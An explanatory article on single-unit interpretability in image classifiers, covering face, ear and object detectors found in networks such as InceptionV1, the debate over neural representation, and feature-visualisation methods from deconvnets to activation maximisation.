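# Neurons that detect ears, eyes and shared themes in vision networks, and what they show about learned concepts

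## What a unit in a vision network is, and what it means for it to respond to something

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the thing in it. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer. Such a network contains thousands of small computing elements, called units or neurons. From 2012 onwards, researchers found that some units respond strongly to faces, eyes and other things that no training label mentioned. This finding bears on whether a network trained only to name things also learns other concepts, and whether people can find those concepts by examining one unit at a time.

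Researchers have examined single units most closely in InceptionV1, a network that a team at Google entered in a 2014 image-recognition contest as GoogLeNet. It serves as the example below.

### From pixels to a label

InceptionV1 takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, and puts out 1,000 numbers, one for each class of object it can recognise. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the 22 layers of adjustable weights in between. These layers compute mostly with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products.

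Take a filter of three by three weights and two patches of a grey image, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 10 (white):

| | Filter | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1, 0, +1 | 1, 1, 9 | 9, 1, 1 |
| Middle row | −1, 0, +1 | 1, 1, 9 | 9, 1, 1 |
| Bottom row | −1, 0, +1 | 1, 1, 9 | 9, 1, 1 |

Patch A is dark on the left and bright on the right. Each of its rows contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, so the total is 24. In patch B the bright side is on the left, each row contributes −8, and the total is −24. A patch of even grey gives 0 at any brightness, because the weights cancel. The network then applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is 24 for patch A and 0 for patch B. This final number is the activation, and a high activation is all that "the unit responds strongly"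 means. (Real filters also add a constant before the ReLU, which is zero in this example.)

The network slides a filter across the whole image and records an activation at every position, producing a map called a channel. Some authors use "neuron" only for one position in the map, but studies of part detectors mostly treat the whole channel as the unit, since every position in it applies the same weights. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 channels. A middle layer, which Szegedy and colleagues label 4e, has 832, each with 14 by 14 positions.

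A reader can see from the example filter's nine weights that it detects vertical edges with the light on the right. Deeper units are much harder to understand from their weights, because their filters run over the channels of an earlier layer instead of over pixels. A three-by-three filter in layer 4e covers 160 channels, so it has 1,440 weights, and each channel is the product of many earlier filters. Researchers therefore often study a deep unit by observing what it responds to.

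Deeper units also depend on wider patches of the image. The width of the patch is the unit's receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for it. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds (k − 1) × S, where k is the width of that layer's filter and S is the product of the step sizes of all the layers before it. With the layer sizes of InceptionV1, the first four steps give 7, 11, 19 and 27 pixels. (Two of the four are pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halve the grid.) By layer 4a the receptive field is 171 pixels wide, and from 4b onwards it exceeds the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that a pixel's influence follows a bell curve over the patch, and that in practice the effective field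 fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

A patch of 27 pixels can hold an edge or some fur, but hardly a head. This fits the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, which says that early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers to objects or parts of objects. In its final steps, InceptionV1 averages each of 1,024 channels over all positions, takes 1,000 weighted sums of the averages, and converts the sums into probabilities.

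At any one position, the activations of layer 4e form a list of 832 numbers. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another. A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 for itself and 0 for the other 831. Because the next layer computes weighted sums, it can use a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) whether that feature is on one unit or spread over twenty. A feature therefore need not correspond to a single unit.

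### What the labels contain

Before training, the network's weights are random, so its answers are useless. For each training photograph, the training program computes a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. The program then calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over the whole collection of photographs many times, without anyone specifying what the units in the middle layers should respond to.

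What the units do therefore has to come from the photographs and their labels. For InceptionV1, both came from ImageNet, a large collection of annotated images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the labels. The training set for the 2012 to 2014 contests has 1,281,167 photographs, each with exactly one of 1,000 labels. The organisers chose the classes so that none is a subtype of another. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The contest labels therefore include no class for dogs in general, so a unit that responds to every kind of dog is responding to a broader category than any dog label names.

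About 40 per cent of the training photographs also have boxes around the labelled object, for a separate task of locating it, but each box surrounds all that is visible of the object and doesn't mark its parts. Russakovsky and colleagues judged it infeasible, with over a million images, to mark the locations of all objects, let alone outlines or human body parts. No class is an animal's ear or eye. The classes do include "ear", meaning an ear of corn, and a few machine parts, such as the car wheel, so a wheel detector is less surprising than an ear detector.

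An ear detector can therefore arise only because it helps the network predict the labels. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, for example, and Szegedy and colleagues print a photograph of each to show how similar they look. Suppose that, early in training, a unit in a middle layer happens to respond slightly more to pointed shapes at the top of a furry head. If that response raises the probability the network gives to the correct breed, gradient descent strengthens the weights from this unit to that breed. It also adjusts the unit's own filter so that the unit responds more to whatever in those photographs helped. After many such updates, the unit may become a detector for pointed ears, even though nothing in the training process specified ears. But the texture of the fur or the snow behind the dog could also lower the loss, so only inspecting the trained network can show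 what it has learned.

### Responding, representing and being used

Suppose a unit in layer 4e has high activations on photographs of pointy-eared dogs. Someone might claim that the unit responds to ears, that it represents ears, or that the network uses it to recognise dogs. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A unit responds to ears if its activations correlate with the presence of ears, which can be tested by comparing its activations on many images with and without them. The few images with the highest activations are not enough. *Learned Features* points out that if they all show a dog and a tennis ball, the unit may be responding to the dog, the ball or both. To distinguish ears from other possible causes, the test images should include ears on animals other than dogs, dogs with their ears out of view, and pointed things that are not ears. Weaker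 responses also matter because they help show the unit's selectivity, which is how far it responds to one category and not to others. A unit with an activation of 24 for ears and 20 for traffic cones responds to ears, but its selectivity is poor.

The claim that the unit represents ears is harder to test, in part because researchers are unsure what "represents" requires. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 people, mostly neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Respondents read about experiments in which a cell or a brain area responds to faces, and rated how far they agreed with different descriptions of the result. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to" and "processes". Their average answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree", although a very large majority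 said elsewhere in the survey that cognition involves representations.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ways researchers use the word "represents". In the loosest usage, common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so "represents ears" adds almost nothing to "responds to ears". Other researchers require that the information be relevant to some task and be in a format that later stages could use. They usually test whether a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can recover it. Still others require that the system actually use the information.

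Baker and colleagues give an example from human vision that shows why the choice matters. People often see faces in electric outlets. If a brain area responded to both faces and outlets, we could say that it represents "a face or an outlet" and is always right, or that it represents faces and is sometimes wrong. Its responses would fit both descriptions equally well. More recordings of the same kind would not decide between them, but an assumption about what the area is for, such as identifying other people, would. The same choice arises for every unit that responds to more than one kind of thing, including the unit for cats and cars that researchers later found in InceptionV1.

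Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks, with three criteria for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the thing. The paper argues that the states that meet all three are generally not individual neurons, or even sets of neurons. If that is right, a network could represent ears without any single unit representing them.

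The remaining claim, that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs, is causal, and the most direct way to test it is to intervene on the unit. Neuroscientists have causal evidence as well as recordings for the role of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Baker and colleagues recount that electrically stimulating the area produces face-like percepts, and that damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. The counterpart in a network is ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero everywhere and measuring what the network can no longer do. A strong and selective response does not reliably predict the result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones, while *Revisiting the Importance of Individual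 Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit caused large drops in accuracy on particular classes.

Even when a unit clearly affects a network's output, what it represents can still be unclear. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog to snap at prey, but they still dispute what the region represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of someone who soaks up spilled milk with a street map of Toronto, using the map but not the information on it. If switching off the supposed ear unit makes the network worse at recognizing dogs, the unit might have been contributing information about fur texture instead. A drop mainly on photographs with visible ears would be better evidence that the unit represents ears.

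### One cell per concept, or a pattern over many

Neuroscientists debated the role of single cells in recognition long before anyone trained InceptionV1. One extreme position is that the brain has highly selective neurons for the things it recognises, such as a cell for one's grandmother in the textbook caricature. The opposite extreme is that recognition depends on a pattern of activity across a very large population of neurons, each of which responds to many pictures.

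The best-known evidence comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The subjects were eight patients with severe epilepsy. To find the source of the seizures, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region central to memory. In a first session, each patient looked at about 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight new versions of each picture that had drawn a response. They recorded 993 units, some of them single cells and others small clusters of cells that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to one particular person, building, animal or object across very different pictures of it.

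One cell fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all at the other pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume (but not of other people in that costume), and her written name. No shared shape or colour could explain the response to her name. A cluster of cells in a further patient responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The two buildings look somewhat alike, so resemblance may have played a part, but the response to the temple comes close to meeting philosophers' requirement that a representation be capable of error.

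Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless did not claim that each concept has its own cell. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Each session lasted about half an hour and covered only a tiny part of what the patient could recognise. If each cell responded to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a set of about 90 pictures would rarely have included it, so the success of the search also counted against the idea. They concluded that the code is sparse, with few cells active for any one picture, and explicit, because a handful of cells would be enough to tell who is in it.

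These recordings show that the cells respond to particular things, but they provide little evidence about whether the brain uses those responses for recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. Rey, Gori and colleagues, from the same group, later argued that the cells tend to lack sensory detail, which the neocortex supplies. The cells are therefore only loosely comparable to a unit for pointed ears, which is entirely visual. Researchers can also study a trained network without the practical limits of recording from hospital patients. They can run all 1.28 million training photographs through it, record every unit's response to each one, and switch off any unit.

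## 2012 to 2014: detectors for faces, eyes and objects that no label asked for

In June 2012 a team from Google and Stanford presented a network, trained without labels, that contained a unit selective for human faces. Over the next two years, other groups found units that detected dog faces in a network trained to name objects, and units that detected beds and lamps in a network trained to name scenes.

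### A face unit from ten million video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), which appeared online six months before its conference presentation, Le, Ranzato and colleagues asked whether something like the "grandmother" cell could arise from unlabelled pictures alone. If it could, they reasoned, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and scaled it to 200 by 200 pixels.

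The network had about 1 billion adjustable weights, more than ten times as many as other large networks of the time, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. It had three blocks of the same design, each with a layer of filters, a pooling layer, and a layer that rescaled each value relative to its neighbours. Unlike InceptionV1, which is convolutional, it had separate weights for every position in the image, so a unit here is one element at one position rather than a whole channel.

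Without labels, training needs a different loss. Each block computes filter responses from its input, and a second set of weights rebuilds the input from those responses. The loss is then

squared error of the rebuilt input + 0.1 × total activity of the pooling units,

where the activity of a pooling unit is the square root of the summed squares of the filter responses in its neighbourhood. The error term makes the responses carry information about the picture. The activity term favours concentrating them in a few places. If the squares add up to 100 within one pooling unit, the activity is 10, but the same 100 spread evenly over four pooling units costs 4 × 5 = 20. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active together into the same group, and the group as a whole responds to a pattern even when the pattern shifts or changes a little.

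To look for a face unit, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the rest were random images from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 cut-off values between its lowest and highest activation, counted every image above the cut-off as a face, and kept the best accuracy. They repeated the test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images. Always answering "no" would score 64.8 per cent, the share of images without the target.

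| Accuracy (per cent) | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best unit after training | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

The simple filters were patches cut from the training images, which the team compared directly with each test image.

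With 81.7 per cent accuracy, the face unit was far from reliable and misclassified about 6,800 of the 37,000 images. The team also chose the unit and its cut-off on the same images it used to measure accuracy, which inflates the figure. The inflation is probably small, since the same procedure on the untrained network scored only about two percentage points higher than always answering "no".

In a control experiment, Le and colleagues ran a standard face-detection program over the training images, removed every image in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit now scored 72.5 per cent. Seeing faces during training therefore mattered, but without them the unit still kept almost half of its advantage over always answering "no". One possible reason is that the faces and the other images in the test came from different collections, so general differences in framing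 or background could help to separate them. Le and colleagues did not test this. They also checked the unit on small sets of faces that they enlarged, shifted or showed from different angles, and it still responded well. An artificial image that they computed to maximise the unit's output looked like a face.

Of the three units, Google publicised the one for cats. Its announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012), said that "to our amusement" one of the artificial neurons had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. The post gives no accuracy figure for this unit, which was the least accurate of the three.

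Others soon obtained similar units at much lower cost. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that could train a network of 1 billion weights on three machines. In a network of 1.8 billion weights with a design close to the original, the best face unit scored 88.2 per cent and the best cat unit 73.0 per cent. A network of 11 billion weights scored lower on both, at 86.5 and 69.4 per cent, so a larger network did not necessarily contain more selective units. *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Karpathy and Ng) used a simpler training procedure based on clustering, which groups similar image patches together. It trained a four-layer network on 57 million small patches from YouTube thumbnails, fewer than one in a thousand of which held a well-framed face. On a scale where a perfect detector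 reaches 100 per cent, the network's best feature scored 86, while a simple filter trained on labelled faces scored 77. Features learned directly from the pixels, in a single layer, reached only 64, so the detector depended on having several layers.

None of this work established what the face unit contributed to the rest of its network. Le and colleagues added a classifier, retrained the whole network on 22,000 ImageNet categories, and reported 15.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.6 per cent for a network that started from random weights. This comparison measures the effect of the unlabelled training as a whole, and they did not switch off the face unit to measure its contribution.

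### Projecting an activation back to pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network with eight layers, five of them convolutional, on 1.3 million labeled ImageNet photographs. They examined it with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse to show what in a photograph caused a particular activation.

They first pass a photograph through the classifier. In the layer of interest, they keep one activation and set all the others to zero. They then send the signal back down towards the pixels, applying three operations at each layer.

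1. Unpooling. On the way up, a pooling layer passes on the largest value in each neighbourhood but not its position, so Zeiler and Fergus store the position in a record they call a switch. If a neighbourhood held the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, the layer passed on the 5, and the switch shows that it came from the second place. On the way down, the 5 returns to the second place and the other three places receive zero.
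2. Rectification. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, as it does on the way up.
3. Transposed filtering. On the way up, a filter reduces a patch to one number. On the way down, that number multiplies the filter's weights and the result is added to the patch below. With the edge filter from the previous section (−1, 0, +1 in each row) and an activation of 24, each row of the patch receives −24, 0 and +24. This is dark on the left and bright on the right, the pattern that the filter detects.

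The result at the input layer is a picture the size of the input, blank except for the structures that contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected units in each layer and published each unit's nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation images, showing each projection beside the image patch that produced it.

Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and for birds' legs, and the projections of the dog-face unit exaggerated the eyes and noses. Layer 5 had units for whole objects in varied poses, including dogs and keyboards. The lower layers also settled earlier in training, within a few passes through the training photographs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

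Projections could also correct a guess based on the patches alone. The nine patches for one unit in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects.

Other papers helped show how far these pictures can be trusted. The same winter, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient of the activation, meaning how much a small change to each pixel would change it. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient calculation blocks the signal if the original value was negative on the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative on the backward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method "fails completely" without the switches. Since the switches come from the photograph, much of the fine structure in a projection may come from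 the photograph too. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argued from a mathematical analysis that the deconvnet essentially recovers part of the input image, regardless of the network's output. If so, a crisp dog's eye in a projection is weak evidence that the unit detects eyes. The choice of photographs doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the unit's activations. A unit whose nine strongest patches all show dog faces responds strongly to something those patches share.

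As a check that did not depend on the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded, at each position, the activation of the strongest unit in layer 5 and the classifier's prediction. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the unit's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In the other two published examples, the unit and the prediction depended on different parts of the picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. In a photograph with people and a dog, the strongest unit responded to the human faces but the prediction depended on the dog, so a strong response to faces evidently did not mean that the network was using them to classify the picture.

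"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tested whether a network represents an eye as the same part in different dogs. The test masked the same part, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and recorded which activations rose and which fell. If the network has a common code for left eyes, the changes should agree from dog to dog. On a score where lower means closer agreement, layer 5 scored 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. In layer 7 the gap nearly vanished (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073), perhaps because that layer distinguishes between breeds. Five dogs are a very small sample, and the score covers a whole layer, so it cannot show whether any single unit detects eyes.

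Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many units had a clear subject, and they removed whole layers but never single units. They also wrote the unit descriptions themselves. The 2018 survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* says a major limitation of the whole approach is that the inventors of a method usually interpret its pictures by eye.

### Why parts help a classifier

An eye detector helps a classifier because later layers can use it for many classes and combine it with other detectors. A network could in principle learn a separate template for each of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds in each pose, but each template would have only a few photographs to learn from. A detector for dogs' eyes can serve every breed and learn from photographs of all of them. Ten detectors that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of classes in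 the ImageNet contest, although real parts never occur in every combination.

Detecting parts also makes it easier to recognise an object when its pose changes or something partly hides it. When a dog lies down or turns its head, the distances between its ears, muzzle and paws change a lot, but each part looks roughly the same. A later layer can add up the evidence for the parts and still recognise the dog if a branch hides one ear.

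This reasoning explains why a classifier would learn reusable pieces, but not why people would have names for those pieces. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) noted that the mouth, eyes and nose have particular functions and familiar names, but a network might divide a face quite differently and recognise it just as well. That makes it hard to decide in advance what a part detector should look like. Scenes are easier, since the parts of a bedroom, for example, are mostly objects that people can outline and name, such as a bed and a lamp.

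### Objects inside a network trained on scenes

Zhou and colleagues at MIT compared two networks of identical design. One was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, and the other on 2.4 million photographs sorted into 205 scene categories, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", with no labels for objects.

They first tested what the scene network needed to recognise a scene. They divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and removed them one at a time, always choosing the segment whose loss least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network gave a wrong answer. This left roughly the smallest image that the network could still recognise. One version of the test used photographs in which people had already outlined and named every object. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the simplified bedrooms, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. Bookcases remained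 in 96 per cent of bookshops and paintings in 81 per cent of art galleries. The network clearly depended on certain objects, but it could do so without having any single unit devoted to beds.

Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 images through the networks and selected those that activated each unit most. They then covered a small square of each selected image, 11 by 11 pixels, and measured how much the unit's activation changed. Moving the square three pixels at a time gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. The changes, plotted by position, form a map of the regions that affect the unit's activation. They centred and averaged each unit's maps to obtain its actual receptive field, which they could compare with the theoretical one. For the scene network, the widths in pixels were as follows.

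| Layer | Units | Theoretical field | Measured field (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 195 | 72.0 |

In an image about 220 pixels wide, a field of 72 pixels can hold a lamp or a person's head, but rarely a whole room. The researchers also used the measured fields to cut out the part of each image that a unit was responding to.

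They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the units, which Zeiler and Fergus had done themselves. A worker saw the 60 regions that activated a unit most strongly, described their common theme in free text, and marked the images that did not fit. The worker also assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Three images that barely activated the unit were mixed in, and workers could submit their answers only if they had marked these as not fitting.

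In each layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75 per cent of the images, and Zhou and colleagues based their counts by level on these units. In both networks, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. The object network had more units for object parts, which peaked around conv4, the fourth convolutional layer. The scene network had more units for whole objects, although its training included no object labels. Each network thus had many units for things one level below its labels, as one would expect if such units are useful as intermediate steps.

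In the last of these layers, pool5, 141 of the scene network's 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people at different sizes or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a particular type. The same layer of the object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs.

Zhou and colleagues then asked why the scene network had units for these objects and not for others. An object's usefulness for classifying scenes predicted how many units detected it better than its frequency did. The number of units had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue, and 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of 8,220 fully annotated scene photographs. This fits the account of parts as intermediate steps, but these are correlations within one network. A stronger test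 would train the same design on different scene categories and see whether the detectors change accordingly.

The workers judged each unit from only its 60 strongest regions out of 200,000 images, so they could have labelled a unit a lamp detector even if it responded nearly as strongly to other things further down the list. For some objects, Zhou and colleagues also compared the regions where a unit was active with outlines that people had drawn, and many units matched very well. Members of the group later based an automatic count, called Network Dissection, on this comparison. The 2014 study did not switch off any units, so it could not establish whether the network needed its bed units to recognise a bedroom. It also assigned no object to 115 units in pool5. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training might have been incomplete, or that these units represented scenes through textures or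 parts of objects instead.

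## Up to 2017: how an image is made that shows what a unit responds to

The photographs that most strongly activate a unit may not show whether it responds to a dog's ears or to the grass behind them. Another approach, called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, is to compute an artificial image by changing the pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Le and colleagues did this for their face unit.

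### Changing the image instead of the weights

Unlike training, activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Let a(x) be the activation that an image x produces, and R(x) a penalty that is large for images unlike photographs. The goal is

x* = the image x for which a(x) − R(x) is largest.

There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the program starts from random pixels or plain grey and repeats the step

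x ← x + η × gradient of [a(x) − R(x)].

Here η is the step size. The program computes the gradient (the effect of a small change to each pixel) using the same backward calculation as in training.

The edge filter from the first section, with −1, 0, +1 in each of its three rows, is an easy example. Before the ReLU, its output is a weighted sum of nine pixels, so the gradient for each pixel is just that pixel's weight. With η = 1, every step darkens the left column by 1 and brightens the right column by 1. Starting from a patch with brightness 5 everywhere, the output goes from 0 to 6, then 12, then 18, and it would grow forever if pixels could take any value. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of d², where d is a pixel's brightness minus 5 (mid-grey), changes the gradient to the weight minus 0.2d, which is zero when d is five times the weight. The image then settles at 0 on the left,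 5 in the middle and 10 on the right, which is a picture of the edge that the filter detects. For a deeper unit, the gradient of the output depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used two kinds of network, trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched the average for the training examples, instead of using a penalty. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

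The function a(x) for a unit in the third layer could have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs only the nearest one. Erhan and colleagues therefore started from nine different random images for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some units trained on digits produced shapes like digits, and some trained on photographs produced corners. When each pattern was fed to all the units, it mostly activated the one it came from. But on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts led to different patterns, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

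Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They visualised the output units, one for each class, with R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of squared pixel values times a constant λ. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training photograph to the result. They maximised the class's score rather than the probability that the network computes from all the scores, because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.88, although its own score hasn't changed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from the scores, but thought the reason might be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

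### Why the plain method produces noise

Without a strong penalty, the result for a network trained on photographs is mostly fine speckle and stripes, which activate the unit strongly but don't form a recognizable picture. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values. Suppose changing any one of them by one brightness level adds 0.01 to a unit's activation. If these effects add up, changing all of them by one level raises the activation by about 1,500, and a person would barely notice the difference. Training constrains the network's response to photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. The same weakness allows adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

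This explains why unnatural images can activate a unit, but not why the patterns are so fine. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively explained this in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Photographs contain much more coarse variation than fine variation. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. To use both kinds, a unit in the next layer needs larger weights on the fine filters. The backward calculation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient favours fine patterns.

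Olah and colleagues pointed to another cause of the noise, which is that some layers move their filter or pooling window by more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs and pixel 4 to only one. When the gradient passes back through the layer, pixels 3 and 5 tend to receive a larger gradient. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard, and each such layer adds its own checkerboard. Olah and colleagues said they did not fully understand the noise.

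### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The penalty on large pixel values prevents extremes but does little about fine patterns. A row of pixels with the values 0, 10, 0, 10 has the same sum of squares, 200, as a row with 0, 0, 10, 10. Total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 30 for the striped row and 10 for the row with a single edge. Subtracting a multiple of total variation from the activation therefore steers the image away from stripes.

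Blurring has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that they applied to the image after each step:

x ← r(x + η × gradient of a(x)).

They combined four such operations. One multiplies all the pixel values by a number slightly below 1, which limits their size, and another blurs the image every few steps. The other two set pixels to zero, either those with the smallest values or those that contribute least to the activation, to leave blank any part of the picture that the unit doesn't need. Measuring the contributions exactly would have required running the network once for each of the 51,529 pixels, so they estimated them by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. The style of a visualisation therefore partly reflects a person's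 judgement of which settings produced good pictures.

Blurring and total variation also weaken real edges. Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale avoid part of this problem because they suppress patterns that depend on exact alignment. Suppose a unit at a fixed position has a filter with the weights −1, +1, −1, +1. A matching row of stripes gives an output of 4, but if the stripes move by one pixel, the output is −4. If the weights are instead −1, −1, +1, +1 and the image contains a single broad edge that matches them, the same shift lowers the output only from 4 to 2. When the program shifts the image randomly before each step, the gradients that build the stripes tend to cancel out, while those that build the edge mostly add up.

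### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. Olah and colleagues optimised the waves and scaled them so that broad ones changed more easily. Suppose the amount of a wave in the image is z/f, where z is the number the program adjusts and f is the wave's frequency (the number of cycles across the image). A change in z changes the wave by 1/f as much, and the gradient for z is also 1/f of the gradient for the wave. A plain gradient step with step size η therefore changes the wave by η/f² times its gradient, so a wave of frequency 10 changes a hundredth as much as a wave of frequency 1 with the same gradient.

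This scaling changes the path the search takes, so it can change which nearby peak the search reaches, but unlike a penalty it doesn't change which image has the highest activation. Olah and colleagues could not say whether it only sped up the search or also led to different images. They treated colour in the same way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the team measured these correlations in the training set and optimised three uncorrelated combinations of the colours.

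Their full procedure for a channel of InceptionV1 was as follows.

1. Start from random noise, expressed as waves and uncorrelated colours.
2. Convert it to pixels and pad the edges by 16 pixels. Shift the image randomly by up to 16 pixels, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding.
3. Run the image through the network and record the channel's activation.
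4. Calculate the gradient for each wave and change the waves to raise the activation. (They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately, with a learning rate of 0.05.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 2,560 updates.

A stronger remedy is to learn from photographs what images look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, a 2016 paper, used a generator, which is a second network that turns a list of numbers into an image. The program adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images the generator can produce. According to Vitalab's 2018 summary of the paper, the researchers trained the generator to rebuild photographs from the activations they caused in a classifier. The rebuilt image had to match the photograph in its pixels and in the activations of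 a separate comparison network. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting pictures "look almost real".

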